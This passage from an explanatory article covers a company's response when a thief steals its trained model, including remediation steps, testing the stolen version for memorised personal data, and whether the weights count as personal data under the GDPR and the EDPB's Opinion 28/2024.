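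4. Fix the weaknesses that the data describes. For the support desk, that could mean updating the old firewall and moving the backups to another network. If the thief also took the email filter, the company should add a second check on large payments, because a retrained filter may miss many of the same fake invoices. It can't fix low morale in a week, but it can warn managers that an outsider may approach unhappy staff.

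5. Run the extraction and property tests on the version that the thief has. Testing the current model could give false comfort, because the company may already have removed the worst records. The results help the company decide which of the slower repairs to do first. It should keep a secure offline copy of the stolen version and repeat the tests as methods improve, for as long as the facts in it remain true.

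6. Notify the people and organisations affected, such as customers whose passwords appeared in tickets. Notification comes last here because the company needs to know what to tell them, but a legal deadline may arrive before the tests finish. An early notice can state what the company trained the model on and say that testing continues.

### Whether the stolen weights contain personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must normally report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. When a thief takes only a model, the company first has to decide whether the weights contain personal data.

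Regulators have disagreed about this. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a large language model does not store personal data, because it breaks text into tokens and keeps only the relationships between them. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from its weights or obtain it through questions, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used.

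Similarly, California's privacy act has stated since January 2025 that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

The evidence on memorisation fits the Board's approach better than Hamburg's. A model can store a phone number as relationships between tokens and still reproduce it exactly. But many models reproduce almost none of the personal details in their training data, so a model trained on such data does not necessarily contain it in any useful sense.

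The company's extraction tests also matter legally. If the stolen version reproduces employees' phone numbers, the company will struggle to argue that the model is anonymous. Tests that recover nothing support that argument only if they were as thorough as the attacks a thief could reasonably attempt, including attacks that use the weights. The company has 72 hours to decide whether to report the theft, so if it hasn't tested the model beforehand, it may have to report without knowing whether the model is anonymous.

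A contract might require notice even where data protection law does not. If the support desk looks after a client's computers and its tickets describe that client's backups, the client needs to know quickly enough to move the backups.
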